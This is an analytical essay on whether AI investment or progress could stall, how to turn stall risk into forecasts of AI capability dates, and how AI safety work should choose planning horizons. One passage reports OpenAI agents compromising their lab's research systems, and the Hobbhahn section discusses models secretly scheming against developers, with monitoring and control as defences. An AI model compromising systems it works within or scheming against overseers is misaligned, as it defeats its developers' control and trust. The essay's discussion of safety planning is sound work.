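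Where the customers get their money also matters, because an AI laboratory that rents a data centre may be paying with its investors' cash. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned, and the difference came from investors or lenders.

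OpenAI's growth may have paused as well. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). Todd had found OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year, which would have raised its revenue from $50 billion to $60–63 billion in those two months. OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, says it is "rapidly growing". Two months at one company cannot establish a stall in adoption, especially if some customers moved to a rival. But 64% a year is a hard enough pace to sustain that even a few flat months would matter.

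Paying customers are not new either. British railways had plenty of paying passengers and freight customers in the 1840s, but investment in them collapsed after companies opened track faster than traffic grew. Demand prevents such a collapse only if it keeps up with construction, so the 64% figure matters here, not the 143%.

### Rich companies that pay for the construction

The internet companies of 1999 had little income and depended on selling shares. Today Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which all have large, profitable businesses outside AI, pay for much of the construction. They could keep building through a slump that would have bankrupted a start-up. Their capital spending also appears in audited accounts, which makes this the easiest of the four reasons to check.

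By 2026, however, the spending was outgrowing the cash that even these businesses brought in. Amazon's operations brought in about $140 billion of cash in 2025, and early in 2026 it said it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year. It would have to borrow or draw on its savings unless its cash income grew by more than 40%.

Some of the borrowing is outside the large companies' own accounts. In October 2025 Meta announced a $27 billion or so joint venture to build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of it, and Meta rents the site on a lease that it can first leave after four years. Meta guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves early. The arrangement spreads the cost and risk to pension funds, insurers and others who buy the debt. Meta's wealth makes the project safer, but Meta no longer decides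 alone whether the next one goes ahead.

The laboratories depend even more on outsiders. When AI leaders called for slower development in September, Hsiao (2026) observed in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that the laboratories have to pay for successive rounds of research while securing data centres for their customers. A coordinated slowdown would give them financial relief, although Hsiao found no public evidence that this was the leaders' motive.

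Warren and Gildea count outside money, much of it debt, among the features AI shares with earlier booms that ended badly. That money became more expensive in autumn 2026. Thompson listed rising borrowing costs among the causes of the fall in Nvidia's shares, and Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies would finance the construction. Companies can still borrow when credit is more expensive, but marginal projects become unprofitable, and the companies with the least cash are affected first.

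Rich backers did not prevent a slump in telecoms either. In 2000 Europe's large former telephone monopolies, which had millions of paying customers, bid tens of billions of euros, much of it borrowed, for licences to run third-generation mobile networks. By 2002 France Télécom owed about €70 billion and had to cut its spending sharply. Profits from its older business had let it borrow more and so overspend by more.

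Large profits therefore protect mainly against a sudden collapse. Companies that have them can finish the projects they have started, so any fall in investment should be slower and shallower than it was for the internet start-ups. But these companies can also decide to stop investing, and their shareholders may want them to. Half of the fund managers in Bank of America's November poll expected at least one of the companies to announce a cut in investment within six months.

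### What could slow AI even if the money keeps coming

The money must go toward chips and electricity, and both are in short supply. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Suleyman put the growth in training computation for a leading model at fivefold a year. If the total supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, one model's share of it must double every year to sustain that growth, which cannot last.

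The slower growth has not yet slowed progress in the models. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up during the same period, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. New chips also run AI agents better than their raw speed suggests. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. But if demand is growing even faster, companies must choose between serving customers and running experiments.

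Power may be the tighter limit. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 lists grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids can now support. This fits Huang's figures, in which demand for chips exceeded the sites and power available to run them.

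Safety measures can also slow the work. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems. In August, further security rules cut the computing power given to its Astra-class models by 59% in a week. OpenAI reported that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. A rule that covers only one class of models may therefore redirect research more than slow it.

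Of the four reasons, only better algorithms offer even partial protection against these limits, because they let each chip do more. A power shortage could slow the growth of computing, and perhaps later of technical performance, even while demand, prices and profits were all high.

### The fall in AI shares

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). It recovered little over the next month, and another drop on December 4 left it at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026). Chip stocks fell much more. The PHLX chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026), and Nvidia was at one point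 down nearly 40%.

This is evidence of a stall in expectations, but it is not yet conclusive, because a stall has to last and two months is a short time. It also does not meet Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash, which is a 40% fall across an industry. An index that has lost a quarter of its value would have to lose another fifth of what remains to reach that threshold.

The fall in share prices is weaker evidence about investment. Investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. These are reasons to expect less building, but the companies had not yet built less. The fall is hardly evidence about technical performance, since Fable 5.2 set its record during or just after the week in which the Nasdaq had its worst day in a year.

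Goldfarb and Kirsch's theory had pointed to this kind of fall a year earlier. For WIRED's *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All* (2025), Brian Merchant asked Goldfarb to apply their four factors to AI. Goldfarb found all four: nobody knew which businesses would profit, investors could buy shares in companies that depended on AI, novices could buy those shares easily, and the story about AI was compelling. He gave AI an 8 on their scale from 0 to 8.

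A co-developer of the theory gave the score and set no date, so it isn't a precise forecast. Railways and radio also attracted heavy speculation, and both went on to spread widely. A high score is a reason to expect volatile share prices, but it doesn't show whether the technology will keep improving.

### From lost funding to slower progress

A slump in shares would affect AI research in two ways, one much faster than the other. The faster way is by making it harder for laboratories that spend more than they earn to raise money. If OpenAI could raise no more money and its revenue stayed the same, it would have to cut its costs by about half to break even. It would probably cut experiments before the computing that serves paying customers. On Cotra's assumptions, halving experiment compute slows algorithmic progress by about 30%. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, progress slows by half.

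That could happen within months, but only at the companies that ran short of money. Others could rent the chips they gave up at lower prices, so laboratories with rich parent companies, such as Google DeepMind, could run more experiments for the same money. The best available model would be affected less than the weakest company, unless lenders and shareholders withdrew their support from all the companies at once.

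A slowdown could be gradual because companies would finish many of the data centres they had begun, as British railway companies did with much of their authorised track. Even if chip sales stopped growing, the world's total computing power would keep rising, though much more slowly. If no chips wore out, a year of flat sales after 2.5-fold annual growth would still add about 92% to the total, a second year 48% and a third 32%.

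AI progress would then slow only after a further delay, because researchers would still have recent discoveries to apply. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests a lag of "maybe 2-3 years" between slower growth in computing and slower progress in AI. This is an informed guess made before the acceleration that METR measured. Faster research could lengthen the lag if AI labour replaces some of the experiments lost to slower computing growth, or shorten it if researchers use up untested ideas more quickly.

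AI's own history is little help in choosing between these. In the 1970s and 1980s, funding generally fell after people became disappointed with the technology. AI has never lost its funding while its models were improving this fast. Telecoms lost funding after 2000 even though the equipment kept getting better and traffic kept doubling, but the fibre was already in the ground and cost little to keep. Data centres need constant electricity, and their chips go out of date in a few years, so a long slump in investment would do more damage to AI than it did to the internet.

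## Turning the risk of a stall into a forecast of AI progress

Suppose a forecaster expects some AI capability to arrive in three years if progress keeps its present pace. To allow for a stall in technical performance, the forecaster also needs to estimate the chance that a stall begins in each year and how slow progress would then be.

### The yearly risk

The stall rate, h, is the probability that a stall begins in a given year if none has begun yet. If it is the same every year, the chance of getting through T years without a stall is

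(1 − h)^T

If the risk of a stall is 10% a year, an illustrative figure, the chance of avoiding one is 90% after one year, 81% after two and 59% after five. Subtracting ten points a year would give 50% after five years, which is too low because each year's 10% applies only to cases that have not already stalled.

| Stall rate per year (illustrative) | No stall in 3 years | No stall in 5 years | No stall in 10 years |
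|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

The formula can also convert a ten-year chance of a stall into an annual one. The historical starting estimate for technical performance, a 20% chance of a stall within ten years, corresponds to about 2.2% a year. This annual figure is probably somewhat low, because the 20% is the chance that progress averages half its former pace or less over the whole decade. A stall would not count if progress stopped completely after seven years, because the average would still be 70% of the former pace.

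A constant stall rate may be wrong for AI. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argued that this ruled out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power holds back AI research, but he still thought such a bottleneck could appear later. On that view, the stall rate is low now and will rise.

When the rate changes from year to year, we multiply together each year's chance of no stall. Suppose the rates for the next five years are 3%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 15% (again invented). The chance of no stall over five years is 60%, almost the same as with a constant 10%, so the two versions would give nearly identical forecasts for 2031. Over the first two years, however, the chance is 92% instead of 81%, so the forecasts for 2028 would be very different.

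A forecaster's estimate of the rate can also fall simply because time passes without a stall. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20% a year, which averages 11%. After five years without a stall, the 20% rate is much less likely, and the average drops to about 7%.

### From a stall to a date

Suppose a capability is six doublings away on some measure of performance, and each doubling takes six months. At that pace, it would arrive in three years. If progress slowed to a third of its speed after one year, two doublings would already be complete. The other four would take 18 months each, or six years in total, so the capability would arrive after seven years.

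If the slow path has a 30% chance, the mean arrival time is

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 years

The median, the time by which the capability has a 50% chance of having arrived, is still three years, because the chance of arrival by then is 70%. The extra delay is only in the late tail, where the chance that the capability is still missing after six years rises from zero to 30%.

The median in this example stays at three years until the probability of the slow path reaches 50%, then jumps to seven. The mean rises by 0.4 years for every ten percentage points added to that probability.

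Real forecasts don't jump like this, because neither date is exact. If both the three-year and the seven-year estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a 30% chance of the slow path moves the median to about 3.7 years. The median is still much less sensitive than the mean to how bad the stall is. If progress stopped for good on the slow path, the mean would be infinite. It is therefore better to publish the probability of arrival by each of several dates than a single average.

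The length of the stall also matters. If progress returned to its old speed after two slow years, the capability would arrive after four years and four months, a delay of 16 months instead of four years. A short stall is a real possibility in AI, since a new training method was already in use when reports of a plateau appeared in 2024.

A stall could also begin at any time, and the earlier it begins, the more of the journey it slows. In this example, a stall that begins after s years, where s is less than three, delays arrival to 9 − 2s years. Combining that with the yearly stall rate gives the following results.

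| Stall rate per year (illustrative) | Median arrival (years) | Mean arrival (years) | Chance of taking more than 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.9 | 19% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 4.6 | 36% |
| 30% | 5.1 | 5.3 | 51% |

The median of a three-year forecast is delayed only if a stall within three years is more likely than not, which requires a stall rate of about 21% a year. For a capability T years away, the threshold is 1 − 2^(−1/T), which is 13% a year for five years and less than 7% for ten. A stall rate of 10% a year therefore delays the median of a ten-year forecast but doesn't change that of a three-year forecast.

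Progress might also speed up, and a forecast that includes only stalls will be too late on average. If the speed of progress doubled after one year, the capability would arrive after two years. With a 30% chance of that, a 30% chance of the stall and a 40% chance of no change, the median is still three years and the mean is 3.9. The mean remains above the median because the speed-up shortens the wait by one year, while the stall lengthens it by four.

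### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress in doublings is METR's 50% time horizon, which METR used to compare o3 with GPT-5. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. For most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled people to do them and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

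A model with a two-hour horizon still fails at many tasks that a person can do in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also compares models with people who are new to the work.

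METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes and horizons were doubling every seven months. Its latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

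A one-month horizon is about two doublings from a one-week horizon. At the current pace, models would reach it in about seven months, in mid-2027. If progress immediately slowed to a third of that pace, they would reach it in late 2028.

The starting point is uncertain, though. METR had warned by May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that error would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

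A more awkward problem is that some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult than those that take two minutes. Lengthening a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed the easy stretch by early 2025, so it can't explain why doublings have become faster since then.

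AI's performance at work is also far behind its performance on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and Naam found that the gap was growing. METR has warned that its tasks are tidy, so some gap is unsurprising. A forecast has to specify whether it is about tests or work, because AI could reach a given level on tests years before it does at work.

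### Forecasts based on slower computing growth

The most explicit published model of a slowdown is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's horizon depends on the computation used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power too. Since both routes depend on computing, the growth rates are proportional:

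future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute roughly in line with the theory, although the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models.

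They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon lags behind the 50% horizon, so more of its growth falls in the slow period. They estimate the delay if growth in computing slows, but not the probability that it will slow.

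So far, progress has been much faster than this model implied. Even if progress now slowed to a third of its current pace, models would reach a one-month horizon before the 2029 date that Whitfill and colleagues projected with no slowdown. In a version of the model with diminishing returns to computing, they projected a seven-year delay in reaching a one-week horizon, which models have already reached.

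The forecast's weak point seems to be its assumption that computing rather than research labour limits progress, since METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged that their model would stop applying if AI research became self-sustaining. The slowdown they describe is not due until about 2028, so that part of the forecast is still untested.

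Two possible causes of a slowdown are reasons to use a higher stall rate for later years. Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2025 article in which Epoch AI researchers forecast that growth in computing would slow because of longer lead times, the delays between planning computing capacity and using it. Epoch later found that the computing power of the chips sold is growing more slowly, which fits this forecast. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* considers a later obstacle, that even millions of automated researchers might have to wait for one another's results because some work has to happen in sequence.

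### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%.

Their forecasts then moved earlier. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A company with such a system would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a more advanced system that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

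These forecasts assume that growth in computing and in the number of human researchers will slow in later years, which makes very late arrival dates more likely, as the AI Futures Project explained to a reader. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly to allow for unknown problems, Brendan Halstead also lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Since August, however, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they exclude deliberate slowdowns such as government limits on AI.

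The group has erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues now infer that factor from METR's report on Anthropic, which influenced their new dates more than any other source. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the report had several plausible interpretations. The group therefore had good reason to change direction, but its date of 2027 should carry a wide margin of error.

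### Scenarios and surveys

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out four scenarios: AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios are based on expert opinion and the OECD's own scale of AI capabilities. According to Pathak (2026), in *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030*, the experts had little confidence that they could predict which scenario would happen. The probability of a slowdown can't be worked out by counting scenarios. Two of the four involve a slowdown, but splitting "continues" into two versions would make that two of five, lowering the share from 50% to 40% without any new evidence.

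The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review for governments, also described a slowdown or plateau by 2030 as plausible, with shortages of data or energy as possible causes, as the law firm Wiggin notes. Its scenarios draw on the OECD's analysis, according to another firm, Trowers & Hamlins, so the two publications are not independent. The report's forecast was that, if progress continued at the same pace, by 2030 AI would be completing software tasks that take engineers several days. By November 2026, models were already completing week-long tasks in METR's tests. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also includes a "Slow Burn" future, in which AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks.

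The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel comes closest to a numerical forecast of a stall. Its members considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. On average, they expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid" when that year came, according to the summary quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

Those figures are easy to misread as probabilities. A forecaster might answer 28% because there is a 28% chance that the whole panel will agree on "slow", or because 28% of the panel is certain to choose it whatever happens. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) pointed out that the institute originally presented the answers as probabilities. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Even in the "slow" scenario, AI becomes more useful than it was in 2025,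 so that scenario is not a stall.

One of the panel's other forecasts already has an outcome. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. At a constant yearly rate, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, so the experts would have been surprised by a success within about a year. This is one question in one field, but the experts again expected slower progress than occurred.

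| Forecast | Date | Treatment of a slowdown | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | November 2025 | Assumed from about 2028, with no probability | Progress much faster than forecast; slowdown not yet due |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Slower growth in inputs; deliberate slowdowns excluded | Too new to score; the August version was too slow |
| Epoch AI | 2025 and July 2026 | Longer lead times; research steps that must happen in sequence | Growth in chip computing has slowed; the second is untested |
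| Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | Two of four scenarios for 2030 | No sign of a stall so far |
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | Slowing or a plateau plausible by 2030 | Week-long software tasks came years early |
| Murphy and colleagues | November 2025 | Experts expect 28% of the panel to choose "slow" for 2030 | Too slow on mathematics |

At least one forecaster gave a date for a slowdown. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, exactly the pace reported in November. Growth had not slowed by then, but the forecast also covers 2027.

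### Errors to avoid

The easiest mistake is to count the same stall risk twice. If a published forecast already includes the 30% chance of a stall from the worked example, and a cautious reader applies another 30%, the chance of no stall falls from 70% to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), and the median moves from three years to seven. Anyone who adds a stall to the AI Futures Project's forecasts should first remove the slowing they already include.

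The opposite mistake is to ignore a risk that the forecast excludes. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that pushed the date beyond January 2030, the figure would fall to 45%. The 25% is hypothetical, but a forecast of what will actually happen needs some adjustment for this risk.

It is also wrong to treat a crash in AI shares as a stall in AI performance. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a crash, a 20% chance of a performance stall if shares crash and a 5% chance if they don't. The overall chance of a stall is then 12.5%, and news of a crash should raise it to 20%. Someone who confused the two would put the chance of a stall at 50% before the crash and 100% after it. If the 20% already includes the effect of lost funding, adding a separate allowance for a funding crisis would count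 that risk twice.

A forecast based on a trend needs an error range that allows for a change of pace. Starting from a one-week task horizon in November 2026, the current pace of doubling every 3.6 months gives a horizon of about 24 years by the end of 2029. The older pace of doubling every seven months gives about nine months. If the current pace lasts for one more year and then slows to a third of that rate, the result is about one year. A measurement error of a factor of 2.3 is small compared with this range, so most of the uncertainty about 2029 comes from how long the current pace will last.

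## Choosing how far ahead AI safety work should plan

People who work on AI safety try to stop AI from causing serious harm, whether people misuse it or it acts against its developers' intentions. They have to choose a planning horizon, the period within which a plan must have its effect. A monitoring tool that takes six months to build is useful under almost any forecast, but a new university department might produce its first researchers only after companies and governments have made the most important decisions.

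Planning only for the likeliest future is risky when a less likely one would do great harm. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to plan only for the likeliest outcome, no eruption, because the town would lose so much if the volcano did erupt.

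### The cost of preparing for the wrong future

Suppose a safety organisation has to choose between planning for continued fast progress in AI's technical performance and planning for a stall. Let a be the loss if it plans for a stall and none comes, so that powerful systems arrive before the safeguards are ready. Let b be the loss if it plans for fast progress and progress stalls. Its staff would then have rushed out stopgaps and neglected slower, better work that they had time for. They may also have lost credibility by warning of something that didn't happen.

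If p is the chance of a stall, preparing for a stall has an expected loss of (1 − p) × a, and preparing for fast progress has an expected loss of p × b. Preparing for fast progress is therefore better when

p < a / (a + b)

If a is 9 and b is 3, the threshold is 75%. Someone who thought a stall was 60% likely should still prepare for fast progress, because the expected loss is 1.8, compared with 3.6 for preparing for a stall.

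| Loss if no stall comes (a) | Loss if progress stalls (b) | Prepare for fast progress if the chance of a stall is below |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 8 | 20% |

These losses are invented, but only their ratio matters. If the chance of a stall within ten years is 20%, the historical starting estimate, preparing for a stall is better only if b is more than four times a. Few people who think AI could cause a catastrophe would accept that ratio, but someone who thinks rushed restrictions would do more damage than AI itself might accept it. Two people can therefore agree on the forecast and still want opposite plans.

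The stall also has to come before dangerous systems arrive. If they would arrive in 2029, a stall that begins in 2032 gives nobody more time to prepare. So p should be the chance of a stall before those systems arrive, which may be well below the chance for the whole decade.

### When to split the effort

In this simple calculation a mixture never beats the better of the two plans, because the loss grows in proportion to the effort spent on the wrong one. In practice the first few people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the hundredth. To allow for that, let x be the share of effort that goes into preparing for fast progress, and suppose the loss is a(1 − x)² if progress continues and bx² if it stalls. The first half of the effort then removes three quarters of the loss. The best share is

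x = (1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pb)

With a = 9 and b = 3, this gives:

| Chance of a stall | Best share for fast progress | Expected loss with that share | All on fast progress | All on a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 7.20 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.13 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 75% | 50% | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.68 | 2.70 | 0.90 |

Splitting the effort helps most near the 75% threshold, where it halves the expected loss, but makes little difference at a 20% chance of a stall. Some work, such as securing a data centre, is worthless below a minimum scale, so a small organisation may do better to commit to one plan and leave the balancing to the field as a whole.

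### How long safety work takes to pay off

The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Work | Time to pay off | If progress stays fast | If performance stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and restricting models inside laboratories | Months | Needed at once | Keeps most of its value, because today's models remain in use |
| Emergency plans built on current techniques | Months | Very valuable | Go out of date |
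| Stronger security for laboratories | Months to several years | Needed, but the hardest parts may come too late | Keeps its value |
| Research on deception by models and on how to train and inspect them | One to four years | Valuable if results come in time | Gains value, unless a new kind of AI replaces the models studied |
| Laws and outside inspection | One year to a decade | Valuable if they take effect in time | Keep their value if they aren't tied to one technique |
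| Defences outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | One to five years | Valuable, but partial | Keep their value |
| Training researchers and founding institutions | Five years or more | Much of the benefit comes too late | Most valuable |

The work that best keeps its value deals with dangers that already exist. Monitoring catches misbehaviour by current models, and DNA screening makes it harder to build a biological weapon with or without AI's help. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that work for a short horizon also builds a community of researchers who could move to other problems if AI took longer to arrive. This makes b smaller, which strengthens the case for preparing for fast progress.

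A long payoff time can be a reason to start early, as with legislation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrated how slowly legislatures move by comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a day to say hello (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). If a law takes three years to pass and a country needs it in 2030, its legislators can't wait until 2029 to see whether AI progress has stalled.

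### Concentrating on the next few years

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he argued for preparing for very fast progress. He thought it plausible that AI could replace the top researchers at a leading laboratory by 2027, and that even people who expected this later should give the 2027 date more than a 10% chance. He then asked what he would tell a laboratory that believed in that date and would accept a delay of no more than three months.

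Hobbhahn's plan assumes no major breakthroughs in safety research. He wanted laboratories to keep models reasoning in text that people can read and that reflects the real reasons for the models' actions. Automatic monitors would check both the reasoning and the actions. As a second defence, he wanted laboratories to adopt "control", an approach developed by the research group Redwood Research that limits the damage a model could do, in case it is secretly working against its developers. He also wanted more research on such scheming, more testing, and much better security. Some security measures take years to develop, so they will be ready in time only if a company starts before it seems to need them.

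The plan is to avoid a disaster until AI can first do research as well as people, and then use that AI to do a century's worth of safety research in under a year. It therefore depends heavily on the AI's research. If the AI is secretly scheming, its safety research can't be trusted, and if it is better at coding than at judging ideas, it may not produce a century's worth of research.

One commenter objected that the plan assumed governments would not react in time, and so left out work that might make them more likely to step in or act wisely. Hobbhahn agreed that someone should write a plan centred on government. Another commenter doubted that leaving out any one of the essential measures would very likely be catastrophic. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept. His concession affects the break-even calculation, because the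 loss from skipping one measure is smaller than that from having no plan.

Forethought challenged the wider belief that work on early scenarios achieves more. It compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date leaves more time to recruit people, invest money and understand the problem. Forethought also guessed that, if people kept control of AI, the future would be 30 to 50% more valuable with full automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On that estimate, cutting the risk of losing control by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

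Forethought thought that experienced researchers who could start immediately should concentrate on early dates, because they might well get useful work done in time. It thought funders should plan for somewhat later dates, because spending tens of billions of dollars well in two years is hard. Forethought called its note rough, and the 30 to 50% figure depends on very speculative guesses about politics after advanced AI arrives. The distinction between researchers and funders is more convincing than that figure, because it depends only on the fact that training staff and starting organisations takes time.

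### Spreading the effort over time

A decade earlier, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had built a simple model of the same choice. He compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", in the following 50. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth half as much on a problem that will receive twice as much work in total. The value of work on the early case, relative to the later one, is

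(probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (usefulness of today's work for soon ÷ for later) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Early AI seemed much less likely than later AI, but by these estimates work on it was still about three times as valuable, because so few people would have time to do that work.

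A second model assumed that work done today attracts more work later, so effort on each problem grows exponentially. Only the probabilities and the amount of past work then matter, and the result was 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. The true answer probably lies between the two models' results. Colleagues' estimates for the last term of the first model ranged from 1.4 to 30, which alone moves its result from about 0.5 to 10. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither case was much more valuable to work on than the other, and suggested a portfolio of separate efforts that leaned slightly towards the early case.

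Both main inputs have changed since 2015. Many researchers now think AI by 2035 is far more likely than his colleagues did, which favours early work in both models. But more people now work on early scenarios, so those scenarios are less neglected.

Ord thinks that people who already work on AI safety may have focused too much on preparing for early AI, while governments have done too little. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is already doubling the pace of science. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving first. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and it can still be the best choice if it is much better than the alternatives.

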